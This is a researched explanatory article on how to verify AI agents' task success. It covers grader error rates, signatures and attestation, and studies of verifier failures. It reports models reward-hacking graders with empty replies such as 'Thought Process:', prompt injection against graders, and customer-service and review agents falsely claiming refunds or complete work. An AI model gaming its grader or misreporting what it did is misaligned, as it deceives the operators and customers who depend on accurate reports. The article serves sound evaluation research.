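# Language-model graders and platform attestation as ways to certify that an AI agent's task succeeded

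## What a checker decides and what an attestation states

An AI agent is a language model that operates other software. It reads a web page or a database record, chooses an action such as a click or an API call, reads the result, and repeats this until it stops. Companies use agents to answer support tickets, book travel and write code, and each job requires someone or something to decide whether the agent did the work. Often a second language model decides by reading what the first one produced and returning a verdict. Another option is to get an attestation, which is a statement from the website or service on which the agent acted, in a form that lets outsiders check who made it and whether anyone has altered it since.

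A verifier is anything that returns a verdict on a task, whether a language model, a program or a person. A grader, or judge, is a language model used as a verifier. The platform is the website, application or service where the agent acts, and the operator is the party that runs the agent and controls its software and logs. The platform and operator may be the same company, as when a shop runs its own support agent. They may also be unrelated parties with money at stake between them, in which case it matters a good deal which one vouches for the result.

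Suppose a customer has placed a $120 order with an online shop and asks an agent to refund one item, which cost $40. The agent exchanges messages with the customer, looks up the order, perhaps calls the shop's refund function, and closes the conversation. The conversation shows whether the agent said the refund was done, but only the shop's own data can show whether the platform recorded one. To check that it was the refund the customer asked for, someone has to compare the item, amount and account in the record with the request.

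Any of these answers can differ from the others. An agent may report a refund that does not appear in the shop's database. A run like this, in which the agent reports completion but the system's state shows otherwise, is a false success. The agent may also issue a refund, but for the whole $120 instead of what the customer requested. If another item in the order also cost $40, it may refund the right amount for the wrong item. Or it may issue the correct refund and lose the connection before telling anyone, so that the task is complete but the conversation looks like a failure. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent can end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

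### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier is a program that extracts the final answer, standardizes its format and tests whether it equals the one in the answer key. This takes little time or computation when a question has one known answer, but the comparison can still go wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the example of a string-matching checker that treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. The method is of little use for checking the refund, because comparing the agent's last message with a reference reply would test the wording of the message.

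Other verifiers run a program. If the agent's product is code, tests can execute it, and the verdict depends on whether they pass. The verdict covers only what the tests check.

A third method is to read the trajectory, the record of the agent's observations, actions and messages during the task. Graders usually work this way on tasks that have many acceptable solutions. The method's weakness is its evidence, because a trajectory contains only what passed through the agent's run, and the operator keeps the log. For the refund, it might contain a call to the refund function and the shop's reply, or only the agent's assurance that the refund was made. Screenshots show even less. A judge of terminal work sees only a small visible window and must infer from it what *OpenComputer* (2026), a test suite for agents that operate desktop software, reads exactly from the application's data.

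In that last technique, the state check, a program reads the application's data after the run and compares it with what the task required. For the refund, it would look for one new entry, for $40, against the right item in the right order. The check requires access to the data, and somebody must have written down the required result correctly beforehand.

The type of evidence and the type of verifier are separate choices, since a language model can read a database extract and a short script can search a trajectory. Anthropic's guide combines different types of both in an illustrative evaluation for a refund agent. A grader scores the agent's empathy and clarity. A state check requires that the ticket be resolved and the refund processed. A check on tool calls requires that the agent verified the customer's identity, called the refund function for no more than $100, and sent a confirmation.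 For the $120 order, the limit would catch a full refund. A $40 refund for the wrong item would pass every coded check, because none of them specifies the item. Reading the same fields more accurately would not fix this, because the fault would be in the specification.

### Error rates and the base rate

A verifier can err in two ways. A false positive is a wrong answer or failed task that it accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer or completed task that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi write the two rates as conditional probabilities:

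- ρ+ = P(accept | the task failed), the share of failures that the verifier accepts
- ρ− = P(reject | the task succeeded), the share of successes that it rejects

Precision is P(the task succeeded | accept), the share of accepted cases that are true successes. Someone about to rely on a single accepted refund needs to know the precision, which ρ+ alone does not determine.

Suppose that a grader accepts 90% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones (ρ− = 0.10 and ρ+ = 0.20), and that 30% of the agent's runs succeed. Out of 100 runs, the grader accepts 27 of the 30 successes and 14 of the 70 failures, so its precision is 27/41, or about 66%. About one in three of the refunds it accepts never happened or happened wrongly. If the same grader checks an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, it accepts 72 of the 80 successes and 4 of the 20 failures. Its precision rises to 72/76, or about 95%, because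 the better agent produces fewer failures for it to accept.

The table carries the same grader across four success rates, with two further measures.

| Runs that truly succeed | Runs accepted | Precision | Verdicts that are right | Cohen's kappa | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.5% | 19% | 80.5% | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 41% | 66% | 83% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 76% | 95% | 88% | 0.65 | 0.70 |
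| 95% | 86.5% | 99% | 89.5% | 0.39 | 0.70 |

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is κ = (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected if each rater accepted the same share of runs but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the 30% case, the grader agrees with the truth on 83 runs in 100. Chance agreement would be 0.30 × 0.41 + 0.70 × 0.59, or about 54%, so kappa is 0.63.

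Papers on graders often report agreement with human raters as Cohen's kappa, which is easy to misread when nearly all cases belong to one class. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) analyzed the verdicts of two examiners who had sorted 60 dogs into fit and unfit for breeding by looking at their left eyes. The examiners agreed on 53 of the 60 dogs, but kappa was 0.18 because they had passed almost every dog. When the researchers rebalanced the figures so that passes and failures were about equally common, but kept the 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

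The Youden index, J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−, avoids this. Each of its two rates is calculated within one class, so the mix of successes and failures doesn't affect it. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that accepts successes and failures equally often has J = 0, however high its raw accuracy. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that anyone choosing a judge to compare models should go by J, because the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by J. With J = 0.70, two agents whose real success rates are ten points apart will appear seven points apart. They describe two judges tested on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% broke a policy. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the rest; the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second has higher accuracy (90% to 85%), mainly because most of the responses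 were harmless, but the first has a higher Youden index (0.61 to 0.49).

That argument is about comparing models, and it only partly applies to certifying a payment. J weights ρ+ and ρ− equally, but a shop that reimburses an outside operator for each accepted refund may lose far more from a false acceptance than from a false rejection, which a person can review. Such a shop needs both error rates and the base rate rather than a single summary number.

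If the error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true success rate from the raw share of acceptances. The accepted share is (1 − ρ−) × s + ρ+ × (1 − s), where s is the true success rate. Solving for s gives

s = (accepted share − ρ+) / J

and in the first example (0.41 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.30. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, in place of the usual practice of reporting the raw share. The raw share flatters weak agents and penalises strong ones. For the grader above the two errors cancel when two thirds of runs succeed; below that point the grader overstates success, and above it, as in the 80% case where it accepts only 76%, it understates it.

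The correction requires someone to label a sample of runs by hand to estimate ρ+ and ρ−. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a somewhat weaker judge, about 200 labelled cases are needed to bring the confidence interval under ten percentage points, even with unlimited test runs. The correction also adjusts only the total, so it can show that about 14 of the 41 accepted refunds are false but not which ones.

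A further assumption is that the error rates measured on the labelled sample will hold for the next batch. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, whose probability depends only on whether the response is correct, from systematic ones, which follow some feature of the response such as its format or a keyword. An agent in training can learn to produce that feature. For example, some graders approve a response that consists of a single colon. If an agent has found such a trick, a ρ+ measured on honest failures is a very poor estimate of how often the grader will wrongly approve that agent's responses.

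### Hashes, codes and signatures

Suppose now that the shop itself states that it has recorded a $40 refund. If the operator passes that statement along as plain text, the customer can't tell whether the shop or the operator wrote it. Several cryptographic methods can tie a statement to its author.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length. If the function is well designed, nobody can feasibly find two messages that give the same string, according to *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Comparing hashes therefore reveals whether a record has changed. But computing a hash requires no secret, so a forger who changes "$40" to "$120" can compute a new hash for the new text. For this reason, NIST's *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards in the Fed. Gov't* advises against relying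 on a hash alone unless the risk of deliberate tampering is very low.

A message authentication code adds a secret key shared by the sender and the receiver. The shop computes the code from the record and the key. The receiver repeats the computation on the record that arrived, and if the results match, nobody without the key has altered the text. But anyone who can check a code can also make one. According to NIST's guideline, when three parties hold the key, a receiver can confirm that a message is intact but cannot tell which of the other two sent it. If the shop gives the operator its key to check refund records, the operator can also write records that pass the check. The operator may be satisfied by the code because it knows it did not write the record itself, but a customer who receives the record from the operator cannot rule out that the operator wrote it.

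A digital signature removes that difficulty by using two related keys. The shop keeps one key private and publishes the other. It signs a record by hashing it and combining the hash with the private key. Anyone can then check the record by hashing the copy they received and testing the result against the signature with the public key. The test fails if even one character has changed, and having the public key does not help anyone to sign. This works only if the private key stays private and the person checking has the shop's real public key, which usually comes in a certificate that a trusted authority has signed.

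A seal is the code or signature that a platform attaches to a statement, and a receipt is a sealed record of a single call or action. A valid seal shows that the text is unaltered and who made the statement, though an authentication code shows only that it was someone who holds the key. A seal does not show that the statement is true. According to NIST, authentication codes do not detect errors that occur before the code is generated, and the same holds for signatures. If a fault in the shop's software writes "refunded" before the payment has gone through, the shop will still sign the mistake.

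The designers of these systems acknowledge this limit. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for digital licences, diplomas and similar documents, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification establishes that a credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer. In validation, the recipient applies its own rules to decide whether to rely on the claims. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a cryptographic system can guarantee that a program fetched a report of rain from a particular website, but not that it is raining. It adds that trust in the source is often a good proxy for trust in the data. For example, a shop's signature on its own refund record is worth having because the shop keeps the ledger and would normally lose something by making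 a false entry.

The operator, for example, can also seal a grader's verdict. The signature would prove that the operator published the words "task complete" and that nobody has edited them, but the grader's ρ+ would still be 0.20.

A seal also certifies nothing beyond the text it covers. A genuine receipt for a $40 refund may be for last week's order, or for another customer, unless the record includes the order, the item and the time. If this customer had also asked for a return label, a valid refund receipt would not prove that the label was provided, so a verdict on the whole task needs further rules about which receipts must be present and how they must relate to each other.

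## Graders that accept a colon as a correct answer

Grading is easiest when there is an answer key. The grader receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and outputs yes if the response matches the reference and no if it doesn't. Developers use graders this way when a short program would be too rigid, for instance because the answer is a sentence or a formula with several equivalent forms. Some of them use the verdicts to train other models, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model being trained answers many questions, receives a reward of 1 for each yes and 0 for each no, and becomes more likely to produce rewarded responses.

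*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed training run. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 30,000 questions, and rewarded it when a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, graded its answers as correct. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It replied only "Thought Process:" to 94% of them and "Let's solve this problem step by step." to another 3%. The grader marked about 90% of these replies as correct.

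### Ten responses that contain no answer

To see how widespread the fault was, the researchers chose ten responses that contain no answer. Four are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are phrases that might introduce a solution: the two above, and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They tried all ten on five test sets, which have about 18,000 questions in total. Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover general knowledge and reasoning. The other three contain mathematics problems, from grade school in GSM8K, high school in MATH and an advanced competition in AIME.

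None of the ten responses contains an answer, so every yes is a false positive. The prompt for the general-purpose graders also required them to answer no whenever a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. The table gives the percentage of empty responses that each grader accepted, averaged over the ten. The last column gives the highest rate for any single response on a single test set. Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are specialised graders that other groups trained to compare answers.

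| Grader | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | All five | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
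| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.5 |

The commercial models did far better on average than the large open ones, but they still had very high error rates in some cases. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a colon on only 1% of the Multi-subject questions but on 54% of the MATH questions. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 54% of GSM8K. On AIME, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87% of the time and a blank space about half the time, but rejected nearly all the other responses. A developer who tried only one or two empty responses on one test set could easily have concluded that any of these graders was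 sound.

These graders date from 2024 and 2025. The newest is the May 2025 version of Claude 4 Sonnet, so the table has no error rates for 2026 models. Newer models are not always safer, since Claude 4 Sonnet came out after o1 and had twice its average error rate.

Agreement with human raters did not reveal the problem. Five of the researchers judged 500 ordinary answers by majority vote. Cohen's kappa with their verdicts was 0.90 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.81 for Llama3-70B. On VerifyBench, a public test of answer checking, Qwen2.5-72B was right 94% of the time. The answers in the agreement test were honest attempts, so the test did not measure how a grader treats a colon.

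### What is known about the cause

Zhao and colleagues measured how often seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, accepted empty responses as correct. The smallest model did so least often, but its verdicts hardly agreed with people's (kappa 0.10). The false-positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

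The researchers conjecture that the largest models may do worse because they solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution. Because the two match, the grader marks the response correct without having used it. The researchers saw this in some of Claude 4 Sonnet's outputs but seldom in other models'. When they removed the question from the prompt, leaving the grader nothing to solve, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate on GSM8K fell from 88% to zero.

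The explanation doesn't fit all of their results. If it were complete, graders should accept empty responses most often on questions that are easy for them. Qwen2.5-72B behaves that way, accepting 88% on grade-school problems and 54% on competition problems. Claude 4 Sonnet does the opposite, accepting 5% on grade-school problems and 28% on competition problems, and Llama3-70B accepts more than 80% on both. On NaturalReasoning, Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the empty responses after the question was removed. There may be several causes, and experiments on prompts alone can't separate them.

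### What failed and what helped

Choosing a larger grader does not solve the problem. People also commonly suggest having the grader reason step by step before its verdict and taking a majority vote over several attempts. The researchers tried both together, with five attempts per response. Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 67% to 51% overall, mostly because of the general questions, but rose from 88% to 96% on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 13% to 40% overall and from 13% to 88% on GSM8K. Llama3-8B's rate on MATH halved. Because the researchers introduced both changes at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of each shift came from the reasoning and how much from the vote.

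A majority vote may not help, because voting makes the grader's more frequent verdict even more frequent. If a grader accepts a particular empty response 30% of the time, a majority of five independent attempts accepts it only 16% of the time. But if it accepts the response 60% of the time, the majority accepts it 68% of the time. The grader accepted many of these responses more than half the time.

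Leaving out the question cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 79% to 3% on MATH and from 54% to zero on AIME. This is less useful outside mathematics, because many answers can't be judged without knowing what was asked. In the refund example, the customer's request serves as the question, so the grader needs to see it.

The most effective fix was further training. Zhao and colleagues started from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. They picked 20,000 of its questions at random, had GPT-4o-mini write a worked solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which was usually something like "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labelled these sentences as wrong and added them to the set. They excluded the ten test responses from the training data. Two Qwen2.5 models trained on the enlarged set, which they call Master-RMs, accepted 0.1% and 0.8% of the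 empty responses, and at worst 2.9% and 5.4%. The smaller one agreed with the human raters as closely as GPT-4o did, so it was not simply rejecting every answer.

Training on truncated answers explains only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, the same 7-billion-parameter model trained on only the original 160,000 examples, accepted 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the model before that training. Some of that drop may come from its different prompt. Adding the 20,000 truncated answers lowered the rate from 1.1% to 0.1%, and the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%.

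Gupta and Joshi point out that these repaired graders have been tested on the empty responses only in a fixed test, never while supplying the rewards in a training run. They also describe another study, *AdvJudge-Zero*, which did include training runs. It trained a grader to reject texts that had fooled it, and this prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused. A further search found new texts that the repaired graders accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Repairs of this kind appear to lower the risk from familiar tricks much more than the risk from unfamiliar ones.

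### Errors on ordinary answers

Graders also misjudge responses that do contain an answer. Gupta and Joshi cite figures from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A language-model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule checker (a program that compares the final answer with the key) accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. If 30% of a model's answers are correct, only 52% of the answers the grader accepts are correct, compared with all of those the rule checker accepts.

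Rule checkers aren't always more accurate than model graders. According to Gupta and Joshi, they recognize 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions, where the same answer can take many forms. In an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct. Rule checkers can also accept wrong answers. One widely used mathematics checker accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. On the mixed questions in VerifyBench, Zhao and colleagues measured 67% accuracy for a rule checker and over 90% for most of the large language models, which is a fair reason to use model graders.

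A model-based verifier can also err mainly by rejecting correct answers. AceMath-7B-RM, a language model trained to score mathematical solutions, accepts 2.0% of wrong answers and rejects 39.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi take these figures from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025). AceMath-7B-RM's Youden index is 0.59, not much higher than the MATH-500 grader's 0.50, but at the same 30% success rate, 93% of the answers it accepts are correct. The wrong answers in this test were made by corrupting data, so AceMath-7B-RM may accept more of the mistakes that models actually make.

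### Errors that a model can learn to cause

In a training run, the damage that a false positive does depends on whether the model can bring it about. The reason lies in how the training works. Much of this research uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization. The model gives several responses to the same question, the verifier scores each one, and every response then gets an advantage:

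A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose first that the verifier's errors are random. A wrong response then receives an average reward of ρ+, and a correct one receives ρ+ + J, where J is the Youden index. Subtracting the mean reward removes ρ+ but preserves the gap of J. With ρ+ = 0.20 and ρ− = 0.10, the average reward is 0.90 for a correct response and 0.20 for a wrong one. This gap of 0.70 still favours correct responses, but it is smaller than the gap of 1 under a perfect verifier, so the model learns more slowly.

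Random errors can also do lasting harm. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that when training penalises a model for drifting from its starting point, as it usually does, random errors lower the accuracy the model settles at. The size of the drop varies widely. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of its training questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards, whereas Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed.

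Suppose that the verifier accepts any response containing a certain word, and that the model answers correctly 20% of the time. A response with the word always earns 1, while a response without it earns 0.2 on average. Training therefore favours the word over correct arithmetic, so the word becomes more common and the verifier's false positive rate rises. Once every response contains the word, all rewards are equal and all advantages are zero, so the model gets no further signal about whether its answers are right.

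Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, introducing one fault at a time into the checker, and then measured how many of 500 new sums each model got right. Before training, both models got around 20% right.

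| Fault in the checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |

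Qwen lost about three points with a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but it lost its ability to do the task with one that accepted a single word as a correct answer. The effect depended on what models wrote along with the word. They could open with "Certainly" and then do the sum as before, so their accuracy stopped improving at a middling level. To use "python", they began writing program code, which they couldn't run, and filled in an arbitrary number as the result.

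The conditional advantage measures this association. It is the average true advantage of the responses that contain a given phrase, and it is negative if those responses are worse than the model's others. Rewarding a phrase did serious harm if its conditional advantage was negative and the model already used it often. At the start, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses and "let me verify" in 5.9%, with nearly the same conditional advantage (−0.13 and −0.14). Rewarding "reason step by" left a model that repeated its instructions and was right 2% of the time. Rewarding "let me verify" did almost no damage, because the phrase died out while the model learned to answer correctly. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding that word had no effect on it.

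An error rate measured before training is a poor guide to what training will do. Egashira and colleagues saw training collapse completely even where the initial false positive rate was very low. In another of their tests, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one. Narrowing the range to only one side of the correct answer lowered the initial error rate but made the outcome worse. Zhao and colleagues' failed run shows the same weakness outside an artificial setting. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which graders with at least 92% accuracy on VerifyBench improved the models they trained. Zhao and colleagues' grader, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 94% on that benchmark, but the model it trained ended up writing "Thought Process:".

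False negatives are usually easier to recover from, because a model can learn to avoid them. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject every answer in English, the false negative rate began close to 100%, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

Even when training does not collapse, using a grader can produce worse results than using a simple rule. Cai and colleagues trained four models each way and averaged their scores over six mathematics tests. All four scored higher with the rule. The gap ranged from about one point for a distilled DeepSeek model to more than eleven for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which reached 41.1% with the rule and 29.6% with the grader. Training with the grader lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score from 12.6% to 8.7%.

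Occasional use of an exact checker reduces the damage. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one on one training step in ten was enough to improve most of the models that had levelled off. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step, and the models usually still produced the rewarded word alongside correct work. This evidence is limited to artificial faults on a single arithmetic task. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model, and that none had yet studied verifier errors in the training of agents.

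### Panels of graders

If nine graders are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict will be right more often than any one grader's. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, err independently. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and treated the most common label as correct.

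The graders tended to be wrong about the same pairs. Kohli computed the correlation between the errors of every two graders and put the average, φ, into a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this comes to 9/4.13, or 2.18. Adding more graders with the same correlation can never raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

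The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2%. Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would have been if the graders had erred independently. All nine graders agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. With independent errors, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

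Using models from different companies barely helped. The correlation between models' errors was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 across companies, and the pair whose errors matched most closely was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the graders reason step by step increased the correlation and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes. Giving more weight to the more accurate graders closed almost none of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters.

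Some of the shared "errors" may reflect doubtful labels, since people disagree about many of these sentences too. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. When the task was to choose the better of two responses, it was worth 1.99. Kohli did not test graders that compare an answer with a reference, so the exact figure may not apply to them. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that these graders share errors too, since Llama3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o accepted "Solution" as a correct answer to 82%, 90% and 40% of the GSM8K questions. Three such graders on a panel would often be wrong together. To check the refund, a shop would probably gain more from one verifier that looks at different evidence, such as the shop's order records, than from several more models reading the same conversation.

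### Instructions hidden in the response

A colon can fool a grader without anyone intending it to, but people can also write text to fool one deliberately. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material that a model is supposed to treat as data, and the model follows them. Graders are exposed to this attack because they must read text written by the party they are judging. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies on the security of graders, one of which demonstrated an injection that makes a grader choose the attacker's response over competing ones.

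In the refund case, the customer, the agent and any web page that the agent opened can all supply text that the grader reads. The Master-RMs' low error rates are no evidence that they would resist such text, because Zhao and colleagues trained and tested them on responses with no content. An agent can also mislead a grader without hidden instructions, by wrongly reporting that it has issued the refund.

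## Customer-service agents that report refunds they never made

An agent's task rarely has an answer key, so a grader must judge from the record of the run whether the agent succeeded. That record includes the agent's own account, which can be false. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, searched for false successes in tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. In the opening example, an airline agent tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of it.

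### Counting false successes

The tasks in tau2-bench involve an airline, a shop and a telecom company. After each run, a state check gives a score of 1 if the company's simulated data match what the task required, and 0 otherwise. Advani used 9,876 public runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents succeeded in 8,146 of them and failed in 1,730.

This score does not show whether a failed agent admitted the failure, so Advani checked each failed agent's final message against two lists of text patterns. One list matches claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set". The other matches admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human". A failed run counts as a false success if its final message matches only the first list, and as an honest failure if it matches only the second. This gave 616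 false successes (36% of failures), 753 honest failures (44%) and 361 ambiguous cases. The patterns agreed with human labels on 91.5% of 200 sorted runs, while GPT-5, given the same job, agreed with the human labels 83.5% of the time.

The false successes in this count can include refunds that the agent did issue. The state check scores the whole task, so an agent that refunds the wrong $40 item and truthfully says "your refund has been processed" gets the same label as one that refunds nothing.

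False successes made up 6% of all runs, but their share of each model's failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model reasons at length before it replies. According to Advani, its reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani's second source, AppWorld, is a set of tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. Its agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody has to interpret their prose. Advani used runs by four older models, including GPT-4o, and left out two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish. In the remaining data, agents reported success in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs that had a status, or 75.8%. The two remaining designs also had 1,042 runs that stopped without writing a status, and counting all of these as failures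 would lower the share to 49%. Even so, the agents' reports of success were unreliable, because they had failed in 71% of the 2,014 runs where they wrote "success".

Newer models also misreport their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review sets of documents or code small enough for the model to read in full. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent did not look at every file. Its report claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs and didn't mention the gap in another 213, so 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. Smyth and colleagues compared each report with the agent's recorded actions, not with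 a database, so their percentages can't be compared with Advani's.

Agents can also overstate success after doing most of the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that merged its changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the result to a different branch from the one the request was tracking.

### Testing graders on false successes

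Advani then tested whether graders could tell false successes from true ones. Each grader output a verdict of "completed" or "not completed" and a confidence between 0 and 1, which Advani combined into a suspicion score. "Completed" with a confidence of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1, and "not completed" with the same confidence gives 0.9.

The test used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. A perfect grader has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the grader tends to give higher suspicion scores to true successes than to false ones. If a grader only answers yes or no, its AUROC is (1 + J)/2, where J is the Youden index. A grader with ρ+ = 0.20 and ρ− = 0.10 has J = 0.70 and an AUROC of 0.85,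 while an AUROC of 0.65 corresponds to J = 0.30.

Five graders each read about 95 false successes and 105 true ones under five prompts. The first prompt showed the whole run. The other four removed the agent's final message, added a checklist, removed everything the agent had said but kept its tool calls and their results, or told the grader to go through the run turn by turn. Three of the graders also had a sixth prompt, which included the benchmark's description of the task and a list of expected actions.

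| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3-70B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 0.576 | 0.573 | 0.488 | 0.530 | 0.478 |
| No final message | 0.640 | 0.551 | 0.521 | 0.534 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.576 | 0.517 | 0.494 | 0.538 | 0.522 |
| Tool records only | 0.605 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.479 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.590 | 0.535 | 0.458 | 0.500 | 0.513 |
| With task specification | 0.632 | – | 0.529 | 0.528 | – |

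No combination reached 0.65. The last row is the most surprising, because a grader with both the list of expected actions and the record of tool calls could in principle have compared them one by one. Advani describes cutting tool arguments to 200 characters and results to 300 when turning runs into text, so some of the evidence may have been missing. With about 200 runs, differences of a few hundredths mean little. All five graders date from 2025 or earlier.

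The test is also harder than ordinary grading because it leaves out the failures that agents admit, which graders recognize much more easily. When Advani compared honest failures with false successes, the honest failure got the higher suspicion score in 70% to 82% of pairs, depending on the grader and prompt.

### Why graders believe the agent

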